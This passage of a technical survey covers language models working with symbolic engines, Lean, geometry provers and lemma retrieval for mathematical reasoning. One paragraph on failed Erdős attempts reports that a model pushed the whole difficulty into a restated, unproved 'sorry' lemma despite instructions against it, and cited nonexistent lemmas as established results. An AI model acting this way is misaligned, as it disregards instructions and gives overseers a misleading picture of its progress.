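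Language models notice some flaws in a problem's premises more easily than others. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) introduces a test of 274 mathematical, logical and everyday word problems, each altered in one of six ways to leave a premise missing or in conflict. Several models scored higher when the alteration deleted a number or made a relation impossible to quantify than when it was a type labeled "qualifier disruption" or "condition contraction". A plausible reason is that a deleted number leaves an obvious gap in a calculation, while a problem with a weakened condition may still look complete. No model did well on all six types of alteration.

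Training can improve this without damaging ordinary problem solving. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on problems with missing premises, then tested them on 450 hard problems that had answers. With eight attempts per problem, the trained models solved slightly more than before, with shorter solutions and less unproductive hesitation.

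Mukherjee and colleagues started from a 2023 finding by Shi and colleagues that irrelevant sentences lower models' accuracy on word problems. Irrelevant premises don't make a logic solver less accurate in this way. If Linh's scholarship follows from two premises, it still follows when fifty more are added, provided the model has translated them all correctly. Z3 may take longer, but its answer won't change. It is therefore safer for a system to give a solver too many premises than too few. The equation tests suggest that strong models now also cope well with irrelevant premises when these are short and formal.

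### When a solver helps with the choice

A CAS can warn of a missing premise much as Z3 does when it reports that more than one answer fits. Suppose the car problem omits the return distance, and the model enters it as an unknown d instead of guessing. The equation becomes

(120 + d)/(2 + d/x) = 45,

and SymPy solves it as x = 45d/(30 + d). The d left in the answer shows which fact is missing. With d = 120 the formula gives 36 miles per hour, as before. With d = 60 it gives 30, the hurried reader's answer, because the two legs then take two hours each. Averaging the two speeds is correct when the legs take equal time, so the reader who answers 30 has in effect added a premise that the problem doesn't contain.

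The warning appears only if the model leaves d as an unknown and the missing premise allows more than one answer. In the problem about eggs packed in twelves and thirteens, dropping the 200-egg minimum still leaves a single smallest answer, so the solver returns a number without a warning.

Conflicting premises give a clearer signal, but a solver cannot resolve the conflict. If a problem gives a rectangle a perimeter of 20, a length of 7 and a width of 4, a solver reports a contradiction, because 2 × (7 + 4) = 22. Dropping the perimeter gives an area of 28, dropping the width gives 21 and dropping the length gives 24. *FlowEdit* (2026) argues that a model should work out all such answers, because each consistent set of conditions defines its own problem. A solver can find these answers once the model has stated the conditions, but which condition is wrong depends on what the problem's writer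 meant.

Checks on units and types catch some bad steps before any calculation. SymPy returns m = F/a if F and a are plain symbols, but raises an error if the model has declared them as vectors. A unit check would reject H/ħ − 1/2, since H/ħ is a rate per second and 1/2 is a pure number. But it would miss the error in a†a = H/(ħω), which lacks the −1/2, because every term is a pure number. Tran and colleagues left unit checking of their physics programs for future work, so their results don't show how many errors it would catch.

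Lean goes further, because its rule for swapping two factors applies only where multiplication commutes. If a model formalizes x and p as elements of a structure where multiplication does not commute, Lean rejects any step that reorders them, and the model has to supply xp − px = iħ as a premise to continue the proof. This protection depends on the model choosing such a structure. If it formalizes x and p as real numbers, Lean will accept a proof that a†a equals H/(ħω).

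## Letting the model propose steps and a symbolic engine carry them out

SymPy and Lean can expose a bad step after a model has written it. In another design, the model only names a move, such as "integrate by parts with u = x", and a symbolic engine carries it out and writes the new formula. The engine is a program that holds the current state of the problem and a set of legal moves. If the model names an illegal move, the state stays as it was. A bad choice therefore wastes time but can't put a false formula into the solution, provided the engine's rules are sound.

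A valid step may not help solve the problem. For ∫xe^x dx, integrating by parts with u = x gives xe^x − ∫e^x dx, which leaves only an easy integral. With u = e^x it gives x²e^x/2 − ∫(x²e^x/2) dx, which is harder than the original. The engine accepts both steps because both are valid. A model that kept choosing u = e^x would raise the power of x each time and never finish.

In the product model, the engine sets the execution rate e to 1, as any perfect solver does. It also makes selection easier, because the software can return to an earlier state and try another move. The model only has to propose a good move before time runs out.

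### Choosing an integration rule

*AlphaIntegrator* (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024) applies this design to integrals. Its engine has 45 rules, including substitution, integration by parts and partial fractions. At each step the model outputs part of the formula, a rule and the rule's parameters.

For ∫x(4x + log x − 2) dx, one legal move is the substitution y = log x. The engine differentiates y, divides the integrand by the result, replaces log x with y, and solves y = log x to replace every remaining x with e^y. The new integral is

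∫(y + 4e^y − 2)e^(2y) dy.

Other rules can finish it, giving 4x³/3 + (x² log x)/2 − 5x²/4 in terms of x. The model chooses the substitution but does none of this algebra.

The model has only 10 million parameters. Its training data came from SymPy's step-by-step integrator, which tries a series of hand-written heuristics. Ünsal and colleagues ran the integrator on millions of random formulas and split the solutions into 42.5 million single steps. To solve a new integral, the model proposes five steps, the software discards any illegal ones, and the engine applies the rest. The search continues from the most probable result, backtracks when it gets stuck, and ends when no integral sign remains.

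On 10,000 new integrals, AlphaIntegrator solved 87.3% with 10 seconds for each, while SymPy's integrator, which supplied its training examples, solved 83.3% with 120 seconds. SymPy missed ∫x cosh x dx, for example, because its heuristic for integration by parts never tries that case. GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from 2024, solved 65.5% of a sample of 1,000 using chain of thought. It usually had a suitable method but made sign and arithmetic errors in carrying it out, the kind of mistake a symbolic engine prevents.

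A comparison with an earlier neural network, which writes the whole answer at once, shows the same effect. On integrals of the form k₁cos(k₂x), where k₁ and k₂ are random whole numbers, the earlier network had no correct answer among its ten best in 20.7% of cases. AlphaIntegrator, with five candidates, never failed. Solving these integrals requires dividing k₁ by k₂, which the engine does exactly. For k₁tan(k₂x), the failure rates were much closer, at 17.4% for the earlier network and 14.1% for AlphaIntegrator. The engine divides just as reliably there, so AlphaIntegrator's failures must come from the proposals or the search.

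The list of rules also limits what the model can propose. The rules would allow the substitution u = x²/√(1 + x), which solves the ASyMOB integral that needed both GPT-4o and Mathematica. But after dividing by the derivative of u, the engine would have (1 + x)/(1 + x + x⁴), which doesn't contain u. To remove x, it would have to solve x⁴ = u²(1 + x), a fourth-degree equation with very long solutions. A person sees that dividing top and bottom by 1 + x gives 1/(1 + u²), but the list has no rule made for that step.

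### How a better proposer shrinks the search

If each state allows b moves and the solution takes d moves, there are b^d paths. The estimate of 244 million sequences for the proofs of Arkoudas and Batzoglou comes from b = 5 and d = 12. With so many paths, an engine can test each one correctly and still never reach the right one.

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, proved how much a good proposer helps. Suppose the model gives every legal move a probability, and multiply the probabilities along the path to the solution to get π. Their method, Levin tree search, always continues from the state with the smallest ratio of path length to path probability, where the length counts the starting state. It examines at most

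(d + 1)/π

states before it finds the solution. The proof is short. Call this bound c. Every branch explored so far has a ratio of at most c, so a branch with m states has a probability of at least m/c. The probabilities of separate branches can't add up to more than 1, so their states can't add up to more than c.

If the model assigns probability p to the right move at every step, then π = p^d and the bound becomes (d + 1)(1/p)^d, with 1/p replacing b. For a 12-step solution, the search examines at most 53,248 states when p = 0.5, 189 when p = 0.8, and 24 when p = 0.95. Without a search to recover from mistakes, a model that is right 80% of the time at each step would solve only 7% of such problems. In *AlphaIntegrator*, the search examined an average of 12.9 states for each integral it solved, compared with 25.6 for SymPy. The training solutions average 8.7 moves, so the search seldom examined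 many states beyond those a solution needs.

One low-probability step can undo most of this. If the model gives eleven of the moves a probability of 0.8 and the twelfth 0.001, the bound rises from 189 to about 151,000. If it never proposes the twelfth move, the search cannot find the solution.

The path length matters because some branches are infinite. A search that always continued from the most probable state could follow u = e^x forever if the model gave it a high enough probability. When states are ranked by path length divided by probability, any such branch eventually falls behind the alternatives. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses the same method and bound to search over steps that a language model proposes.

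### Adding points to a diagram

The only hard part of a geometry proof is often one surprising step. The proof may depend on a point that the problem never mentions, and there are infinitely many points to choose from. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, in which a language model adds points and a symbolic engine makes all the deductions.

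Suppose triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that angles B and C are equal. The engine first derives everything it can from the given facts but doesn't reach the goal. The model then proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC. The engine derives BD = DC, so triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides and therefore equal angles, which completes the proof. If the engine still hadn't reached the goal, the model would add another point and the engine would run again.

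The engine alternates between two methods. One applies geometric rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". The other writes equal angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and combines them. For example, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d it gets a + c = 2b and a + c = 2d, so b = d. The engine never has to choose which step to take, because it keeps applying both methods until nothing new follows. It can also trace a conclusion back to the facts it used. On a 2004 problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students, this showed that a point the problem specified as a midpoint did not have to be one.

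Trinh and colleagues trained the model without any human proofs. They generated random diagrams, had the engine derive facts from them, and traced each fact back to the points its proof used. If a proof used a point that the statement of the fact did not need, the model trained on that point as an example of a useful addition. Of the 100 million theorems they generated, about 9 million had proofs that used such points.

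The model proposes 32 continuations for each diagram and may add up to 16 points, which allows 32^16, or about 10^24, sequences. The software keeps only the 512 most promising after each round, so it evaluates at most 262,144 diagrams. Keeping eight instead of 512 reduced the number of problems solved from 25 to 21.

The test had 30 IMO geometry problems. The table separates the engine's contribution from the model's.

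| System | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing complete proofs | 0 |
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
| Engine with rules and algebra | 14 |
| Full engine, points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| Full engine, points from a model trained only on proofs with added points | 21 |
| Full engine, points from AlphaGeometry's model | 25 |

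The engine alone solved nearly half the problems, and it solved 11 more with points proposed by AlphaGeometry's model. With GPT-4's points it solved only one more, so a general model of that time was a poor source of them. AlphaGeometry's model first trained on all the proofs, including those in which the engine needed no help. This seems to have taught it which points the engine could use, since the system solved only 21 problems without that training (sixth row).

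Later work showed that the model deserved much less of the credit. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reports that symbolic methods alone solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop, with five minutes for each. The methods included Wu's, which turns a diagram into polynomial equations. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), Duan, Liang and colleagues built an engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's. It solved 15 problems on its own, 25 with randomly chosen added points, and 28 with a simple rule for choosing them.

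The rule has the program draw the diagram using numerical coordinates and look for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. The program then adds some of those points and runs the engine again. The coordinates only help choose which points to add, and the engine still has to prove the result.

Thirty problems is a small set, and most of them are fairly easy for an olympiad. Duan and colleagues therefore collected 409 problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The scores are percentages, measured under roughly equal computing budgets, with 2,048 attempts each for the random points and the rule.

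| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | Rule for choosing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 73.3 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 39.3 | 55.4 | 77.7 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 40.8 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 11.6 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

On the easier problems, a fast engine can try so many diagrams that random points work as well as those from AlphaGeometry's model. On the harder ones, all three methods do badly. Four times as many attempts raised the rule's overall score only from 64.3% to 70.2%. A better proposer matters most when more attempts by the engine can't make up for a poor one.

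AlphaGeometry2 improved both the model and the engine. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that it solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. The new engine is more than 300 times faster, and its language can express 88% of the problems instead of 66%. Because the researchers changed so much at once, we can't tell from the total how much the stronger model contributed.

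One of their examples uses a point that would be hard to find by listing coincidences. Lines a and b meet at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a circle. The model adds X′, a point where a meets the circle. The engine proves that X′ also lies on b, so X and X′ are the same point and X is on the circle. In a numerical drawing X′ coincides with X, so the new point seems to add nothing. Duan and colleagues had to add a special rule for such duplicates, which the original AlphaGeometry engine could not handle.

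Whether a wrong choice by the model can corrupt the result depends on the engine. Duan and colleagues found that AlphaGeometry's published proof for a 2020 IMO problem is wrong because one step assumes, without justification, that three points lie on a line. The engine made this mistake, not the model. Without that proof, AlphaGeometry's correct score is 24.

### Open conjectures in Lean

Lean reduces this risk because a small core program, its kernel, checks every step of the finished proof. It also covers far more mathematics than a geometry engine. However, the model has to write proof code, which Lean accepts or rejects, instead of picking from a short list of moves.

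In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested this on open problems with AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system. They began with 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Their best agent settled 9 of the Erdős problems (2.5%) and proved 44 of the OEIS conjectures (8.9%). The team also checked that each settled Lean statement matched the original question.

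Their simplest agent is a loop around Gemini 3.1 Pro. It starts with a Lean file that states the theorem and, in place of a proof, has the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder. The model edits the file in small pieces, and after each edit Lean compiles it and returns any errors. If a "sorry" remains when the session ends, the model writes a note on what it learned, and a new session starts from the current file. Many copies run separately until one succeeds.

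The full agent adds two parts. One is AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system for olympiad problems, which tries to fill individual gaps. The other is a shared store of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares them and ranks them by how plausible the remaining gaps look, how clear the strategy is and how new the idea is. The software converts the rankings into a rating q between 0 and 1 and continues from the proof with the highest value of

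q + 0.2 × √V/(v + 1),

where v is how often it has already chosen that proof and V is the total number of choices. With V = 100, a proof rated 0.9 that the software has chosen 19 times scores 1.0. One rated 0.3 that it has chosen once scores 1.3 and goes next. The formula thus favors promising proofs without abandoning the neglected ones.

One of the solved problems, posed in 1970, asks for an infinite set of whole numbers in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones. The set must also be dense enough to have at least a constant times √N members up to every large N. The agent built the set from widely separated blocks and assigned each block its own odd prime. Every number in a block is a multiple of that block's prime, and every number in a later block leaves remainder 1 when divided by that prime.

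Suppose a divides b + c, where b and c are both larger than a. If b or c is in a later block than a, b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by the prime, but it should leave 0. If all three are in the same block, they differ by at most 10%, so b + c is more than 2a and at most 2.2a, and a can't divide it. The agent also kept evenly spaced triples out of each block, but the proof doesn't need this because b and c are both larger than a. Lean can confirm that the argument is valid, but it doesn't show that part of the construction is unnecessary, and it could not have produced the idea of using blocks.

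Tsoukalas and colleagues then reran the simple agent on the nine Erdős problems the full agent had solved, and it solved them all. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest, numbers 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others in the main comparison. A solution cost a few hundred dollars, but that figure excludes the cost of the 344 problems on which the search found nothing. The comparison covers only problems the full agent had already solved, so it can't show whether the simple agent would have solved others.

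Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, improved the simple loop without adding a search strategy. Their program compiles every edit, lets the model search Lean's library and test proof fragments, and summarizes the work whenever the context grows long. The table compares it with the DeepMind agents on five Erdős problems, with all systems using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs are averages for successful searches.

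| System | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's simple loop, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| DeepMind's full agent | 76% | $317 |
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

The table excludes problem 125, where Lean timed out in all sixteen h1 attempts and the full agent kept its advantage. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also settled eight of 236 problems listed as open. Complicated search strategies therefore seem useful mostly for making up for a weaker model or an inefficient connection to Lean.

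Other groups have adopted the loop. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses a simple agent with a spending limit of $50 or $200 per conjecture, and *Eureka* (2026) offers a public service that fills the gaps in Lean files that users submit.

### What a rejected step reveals

Engines differ in how much feedback they give after a failure, but the model still has to come up with the next idea. AlphaIntegrator's engine reports only that a move changed nothing. Lean identifies the step that failed and lists the goals that remain to be proved. AlphaProof can sometimes disprove a statement left as a gap in a proof, which shows that the model should abandon that line of proof.

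Tsoukalas and colleagues read the highest-rated unfinished proofs from failed attempts at Erdős problems. They often found that the model had moved the whole difficulty into a single helper lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words and was left unproved with "sorry". Lean still compiles such a file, and everything around the gap is correct. The model kept doing this even when told not to. In other files, the gap was a lemma that the model described as an established result but that did not exist. The final check rejects any file containing "sorry", so no false proof was accepted, but the search was no closer to a solution.

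Frequent feedback still helps. With Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. AxProverBase, a loop that rewrites the entire proof after each round of errors, solved 18. Part of the gap comes from h1's library search and cheaper reuse of earlier text, but h1 still solved 49 without its search and inspection tools. Small edits let Lean test one choice at a time, so the model can change only the part that fails.

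Feedback can't replace a good proposer, though. Tsoukalas and colleagues reran their simple loop with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, giving each 100 copies and 24 hours per problem. With the same compiler and error messages as before, neither model solved any of the nine problems. AlphaProof, searching on its own, didn't solve any either.

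## Finding the right lemmas in a formal library

A Lean proof rarely starts from first principles, because it can cite lemmas that other people have proved. Most of these are in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Lean Finder V2* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mathlib contained more than 400,000 theorems and definitions in about 10,000 files by September 2026. Three years earlier, *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) extracted 130,262 from it. An undated count on the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page lists 588 contributors and about two theorems for every definition.

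Mathlib is a stricter knowledge base than a textbook. Every statement includes its conditions, and Lean won't apply a theorem until the model has proved that those conditions hold. This guards against the misapplied theorems that Yoshida and colleagues often found in Llama's solutions, but the model still has to find a theorem that fits.

### Ranking lemmas for a goal

Premise selection in a formal library is a search task. The input is the current goal and the facts available so far, and the output is a list of the library's theorems, ranked by how likely they are to help.

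Suppose the goal is to prove that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n, an example from *LeanDojo*. The library defines gcd by two rules, gcd(0, y) = y and gcd(x + 1, y) = gcd(y mod (x + 1), x + 1). If n is 0, the first rule finishes the proof. Otherwise the second rule turns the goal into

gcd(n mod n, n) = n.

The lemmas mod_self (n mod n = 0) and gcd_zero_left (gcd(0, x) = x) complete the proof. The original statement doesn't mention remainders, and mod_self is in a different file. A model that hasn't memorized mod_self has to search for it.

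Lean narrows the search because a proof can use only facts from earlier in the same file or from imported files. In the 2023 library, that left an average of 33,160 candidates out of 130,262.

Researchers score these searches by recall at k, the share of the needed premises that appear among the first k results. If the first ten results for the gcd goal include mod_self but not gcd_zero_left, recall at 10 is 50%. Recall at 1 can't exceed 50% for this proof, because the proof needs both lemmas and each result is a single lemma.

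A proof usually needs all its lemmas, so a search with high recall can still leave many proofs incomplete. If a proof needs five lemmas and a search finds each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. To find all five 90% of the time, it would have to find each one about 98% of the time. The 59% is for a single search for a single proof, and an agent can do better by rewording the search, proving a missing lemma itself or trying a different proof.

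### Passing facts to automatic provers

Sledgehammer, a tool in the proof assistant Isabelle, is the oldest of these methods still in wide use. It connects Isabelle to automatic provers such as Vampire, E and Z3, which search for a proof in a simpler logic without human help.

Sledgehammer first filters the library down to a few hundred facts. One of its filters, MePo, scores a fact by the symbols it shares with the goal and gives rare symbols more weight. It then adds the symbols of the accepted facts to those of the goal and repeats the process. Sledgehammer translates the goal and the selected facts for the automatic provers and runs them under a time limit. If one finds a proof, Sledgehammer uses the facts from that proof to rebuild it with Isabelle's own rules, so a bug in an outside prover can't put a false theorem into Isabelle.

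In a proof that √2 is irrational, a person can write just the main steps: √2 = a/b in lowest terms, so 2b² = a², so a is even, and so on. For the step from 2b² = a² to "a is even", Sledgehammer finds two library facts, one of which gives the condition for a power to be even.

In *Thor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) let a language model call Sledgehammer because the model was bad at naming premises. Only 1.9% of the steps it wrote with premises advanced the proof, compared with 28.2% of the steps without any. Before training, they tried Sledgehammer on the proof states in the training data and, wherever it succeeded, replaced the human step with a marker for calling it. The model therefore learned when to call Sledgehammer without having to learn which premises to cite.

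On 3,000 test theorems from Isabelle's archive, the language model alone proved 39.0% and Sledgehammer alone proved 25.7%, and 48.8% were proved by at least one of them. Thor, which combines them, proved 57.0%, so at least 8.2% of the theorems needed both in the same proof. The model did the steps that Sledgehammer couldn't, such as choosing an induction, and Sledgehammer finished the smaller goals that remained. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model to write the premises as well, the score fell to 55.4%.

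In Sledgehammer, the solver chooses the premises, which makes it a partial exception to the claim by Meadows, James and Freitas that a solver doesn't help a model choose them. It can do this only because it has a library to search, and that pairing of solver and library is close to the combination they recommended.

### Goals and lemmas as vectors

Shared symbols are a crude measure of relevance. A learned retriever instead uses a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each goal and each lemma into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It ranks the lemmas by cosine similarity,

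(u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u is the goal's vector and v the lemma's. The value is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The system computes the lemma vectors once and stores them, so each new goal needs only one more pass through the encoder.

ReProver, the system in *LeanDojo*, trains its encoder on human proofs. Each example pairs the goal before a proof step with a lemma that the step used. Training makes the goal's encoding more similar to that lemma's and less similar to those of lemmas the step didn't use. Early versions often retrieved a wrong lemma from the same file as the right one, so Yang and colleagues added unused lemmas from that file to the training examples. This raised recall at 10 from 33.1% to 38.4%, compared with 17.2% for a keyword search.

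ReProver combines the 100 highest-ranked lemmas with the goal, cuts whatever doesn't fit in the input, and has a second network write the next proof step. Lean runs the step, and the search continues from the most promising state.

Yang and colleagues tested ReProver on two splits of Mathlib. The first assigns theorems to training or testing at random. Because Mathlib has many near-duplicates, such as two lemmas about quaternions with identical proofs, a model can sometimes solve a test theorem in this split by copying. In the harder split, every test proof uses at least one premise that no training proof used, and recall at 10 fell to 27.6%.

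*LeanDojo*'s encoder learns to predict which lemmas the next proof step will use. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes LeanPremise, an encoder trained to find the lemmas that finish a whole goal. LeanHammer, a Lean tool similar to Sledgehammer, uses LeanPremise. The table gives the share of theorems that LeanHammer proved with premises from different sources. The Mathlib test has 500 theorems, and the outside projects are six Lean developments not in the training data.

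| Source of premises | Recall at 32 (%) | Proved, Mathlib (%) | Proved, outside projects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.9 | 14.9 |
| ReProver's retriever | 38.7 | 12.0 | – |
| MePo, by shared symbols | 42.1 | 26.3 | – |
| LeanPremise | 72.7 | 30.1 | 20.7 |
| The human proof | 100 | 41.0 | 26.1 |

The last row shows that LeanHammer still failed on 59% of the Mathlib theorems when given every premise from the human proof. Perfect premise selection would therefore add about 11 points to LeanPremise's score. Some of the failed theorems need induction or arithmetic, which LeanHammer's provers don't support, and others use features of Lean that don't translate well into simpler logic.

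The second row shows that LeanHammer did worse with ReProver's premises than with none. LeanHammer works under a time limit, and the poor premises probably used up time that its built-in rules needed.

### Searching by text or by meaning

Recent agents search the library themselves, several times during a proof, in three main ways. Loogle finds entries by name or by the form of a formula, so an agent can look for lemmas in which a remainder equals 0. Semantic search engines accept a description in ordinary language and compare vectors, much as ReProver does. An agent can also search Mathlib's files for a word and read the code around it.

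Short queries make semantic search difficult. Lu and colleagues give the example of a lemma stating that a constant function is even, meaning that f(−x) = f(x). The lemma ranked first when the query was a full sentence with the types and the formula, but seventh when it was "constant function invariant under input negation", which doesn't contain the word "even". In their samples of real queries, the median length was 16 tokens for people and 15 for coding agents, compared with 82 for the descriptions used to train earlier engines.

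The search engine Lean Finder V2 was trained on harder queries. One model writes a short query for a known lemma and earns a reward if the search engine ranks that lemma between sixth and hundredth. Another model checks whether the query describes the lemma, and if it doesn't, the query earns nothing. The search engine then trains on these queries, and the cycle repeats. On 810 short queries written by people, two rounds raised recall at 10 from 76.0% to 89.3%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 74.7% by searching the library's documentation and using the Mathlib names its model had learned.

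These queries each describe a single known lemma, so 89.3% is close to the 0.9 in the five-lemma example. The search is much harder when a proof needs several lemmas and nobody has described them. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSearch v2*, illustrate this with a standard exercise, which is to prove that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) is irreducible over the integers for every prime p. The textbook proof substitutes x + 1 for x and applies Eisenstein's criterion. Mathlib offers a shorter route through cyclotomic polynomials, using three lemmas from different parts of the library:

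- The sum 1 + x + ⋯ + xⁿ⁻¹, multiplied by x − 1, equals xⁿ − 1.
- For a prime p, the cyclotomic polynomial Φₚ is 1 + x + ⋯ + xᵖ⁻¹.
- Every cyclotomic polynomial Φₙ with n > 0 is irreducible over the integers.

The exercise doesn't mention cyclotomic polynomials, so comparing it with each lemma is unlikely to find all three. LeanSearch v2 has a language model write a proof plan with a search query for each step. Another model discards irrelevant results, and a third call is used to check whether the library supports the plan. If the library doesn't, the model revises the plan, up to three times.

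On 69 theorems recently added to Mathlib, the first ten results contained 46.1% of the needed premises, counting interchangeable lemmas as one. Retrievers that used only the formal goal found at most 9.3%. This suggests that premise selection and operation selection are hard to separate, since a model often has to choose an approach before it can search for the right premises.

LeanSearch v2 found the complete set of premises for 30.4% of the theorems. A typical theorem needed three, and a search with an independent 46.1% chance of finding each one would find all three only about 10% of the time. The 30.4% figure is higher partly because some theorems need only one premise and the count accepts alternative proofs written by experts.

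### What retrieval adds to the number of proofs

Recall matters only if it leads to more finished proofs or cheaper ones. The table shows the percentage of theorems that four systems proved with and without retrieval. ReProver had one ten-minute attempt at each of 2,000 theorems. In *Hilbert* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro splits a theorem into smaller goals and a specialized prover model attempts each one. Gao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight rounds to correct its proof. Lu and colleagues gave Claude Code with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 a fixed budget for each problem. FATE-H is a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems.

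| System | Test | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReProver, 2023 | Mathlib, random split | 47.6 | 51.2 |
| ReProver, 2023 | Mathlib, unseen premises | 23.2 | 26.3 |
| *Hilbert*, 2025 | miniF2F, 244 contest problems | 97.9 | 99.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 with LeanSearch v2, 2026 | FATE-H | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 with LeanSearch v2, 2026 | 50 recent Mathlib theorems | 4.0 | 14.0 |
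| Sonnet 5 with Lean Finder V2, 2026 | FATE-H | 34.0 | 39.3 |

Retrieval gave ReProver modest gains of 3.6 points on the random split and 3.1 points on the split where each proof needs a lemma the model has never seen in use. The second split had a lower starting score, so its relative gain was larger, at 13% compared with 8%.

Retrieval helped *Hilbert* solve only three more problems, since the system had almost none left to solve. It mainly reduced the work needed. On problems that needed splitting, Gemini used an average of 2.3 million tokens with retrieval and 4.0 million without, partly because wrong theorem names caused fewer failures.

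On FATE-H, the gain from a search engine depended heavily on the system using it. Across the two studies, LeanSearch v2 without its planning stage raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 4% to 14%, but Claude Code's only from 34% to 36%. Claude Code ran Sonnet 5, a stronger model, and could search Mathlib's files as text even without a search engine, so its 34% baseline already included access to a knowledge base. Two other engines lowered Claude Code's score, to 30.7% and 27.3%. Lu and colleagues suggest that a search engine's results have to be good enough to justify the budget an agent spends reading them.

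A similar result comes from *AutoformBench*, whose tasks give the model a theorem from an advanced textbook to prove in Lean. On 72 of these tasks, the researchers removed tools one at a time and in combination:

| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, three runs | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| No Loogle | 44 | 35 |
| Loogle, but no way to run Lean | 4 | 1 |

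GPT-5.6 Sol made a median of 62 Loogle searches per run when the tool was available. Without Loogle, it read files instead, with the median rising from about 7 file reads to 55. Losing Lean's feedback was far more damaging, because a lemma that looks right often doesn't fit the goal exactly, and the model can find this out only by trying it.

*WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs together with proofs of their correctness, also had the same pass rates with or without Loogle and a semantic search engine. With these tools, the agent used more compute on searching and summarizing.

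Strong models gain less from lemma retrieval because they already remember much of Mathlib, can read its files, and can prove a missing lemma themselves. They also seem to know much of the mathematics in textbooks. When *AutoformBench* removed the textbook's explanation and proof but kept the formal statement, Claude Opus 5 solved 200 of 341 problems, compared with 204 when it had the text. In one case, following the textbook's argument led Opus to lose a condition on the rank of a matrix, but without the text it found a proof that worked.

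Language models still get the names of library lemmas wrong. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, instructs its agent to search for any name it isn't sure of. The instructions list inventing lemma names as one of three mistakes behind most failures.

### New definitions and renamed lemmas

A retriever can find a lemma written too recently for a model to have memorized, because its encoder can compute a vector for any new statement. When a user calls LeanHammer, it sends the definitions and lemmas from the user's own files to the retriever along with the goal. In the six outside projects, the premises LeanPremise retrieved led to 79% as many proofs as the premises from human proofs did. Within Mathlib the figure was 73%, so the retriever worked about as well on unfamiliar material. Results varied widely by project, with the share of theorems proved rising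 from 6% to 24% in one and staying at zero in another.

Sometimes the library doesn't contain the lemma a proof needs. A search can show that the lemma is missing, but the model has to decide what to build in its place. *AutoformBench* deliberately uses theorems that Mathlib doesn't cover directly. GPT-6 Astra, which solved 281 of the 341 problems, wrote new helper lemmas for 93% of its proofs and new definitions for 73%. The median proof used 20 new lemmas and three new definitions.

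Mathlib also changes constantly. Contributors generalize theorems, rename them and move them between files, and *Growing Mathlib* (2025) warns that code written for one version may not compile with a later one. A rename is easy to fix because contributors can mark the old name as deprecated, and Lean displays a warning with the new name. If a theorem's conditions or form have changed, the model may have to rewrite the proof step.

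A model learns from the Mathlib versions in its training data, and a search engine covers the version its developers indexed. Gao and colleagues sampled 200 Mathlib entries, and 29 of them were missing from the index of at least one engine they compared. Searching the installed files avoids this problem because Lean checks the proof against those same files.

*A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring with an Open-Weight Model* (2026) combines both kinds of search. Its agent, which shortens and improves existing proofs, searches Mathlib with a semantic engine and is instructed to test each result in Lean because the versions may differ. A separate tool searches the current project, which the semantic engine doesn't cover. This tool leaves out names that aren't available at that point in the proof and gives each remaining lemma's statement as Lean reads it there.

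## Querying a knowledge base for problems stated in ordinary language

When a problem is stated in ordinary language, a search engine has only a question or a story to work from, and nothing stops a model from retrieving a fact and using it where it doesn't apply. In Lean, a search starts from an exact goal, and Lean rejects any use of a lemma whose conditions the model hasn't proved.

### Matching a problem to a definition

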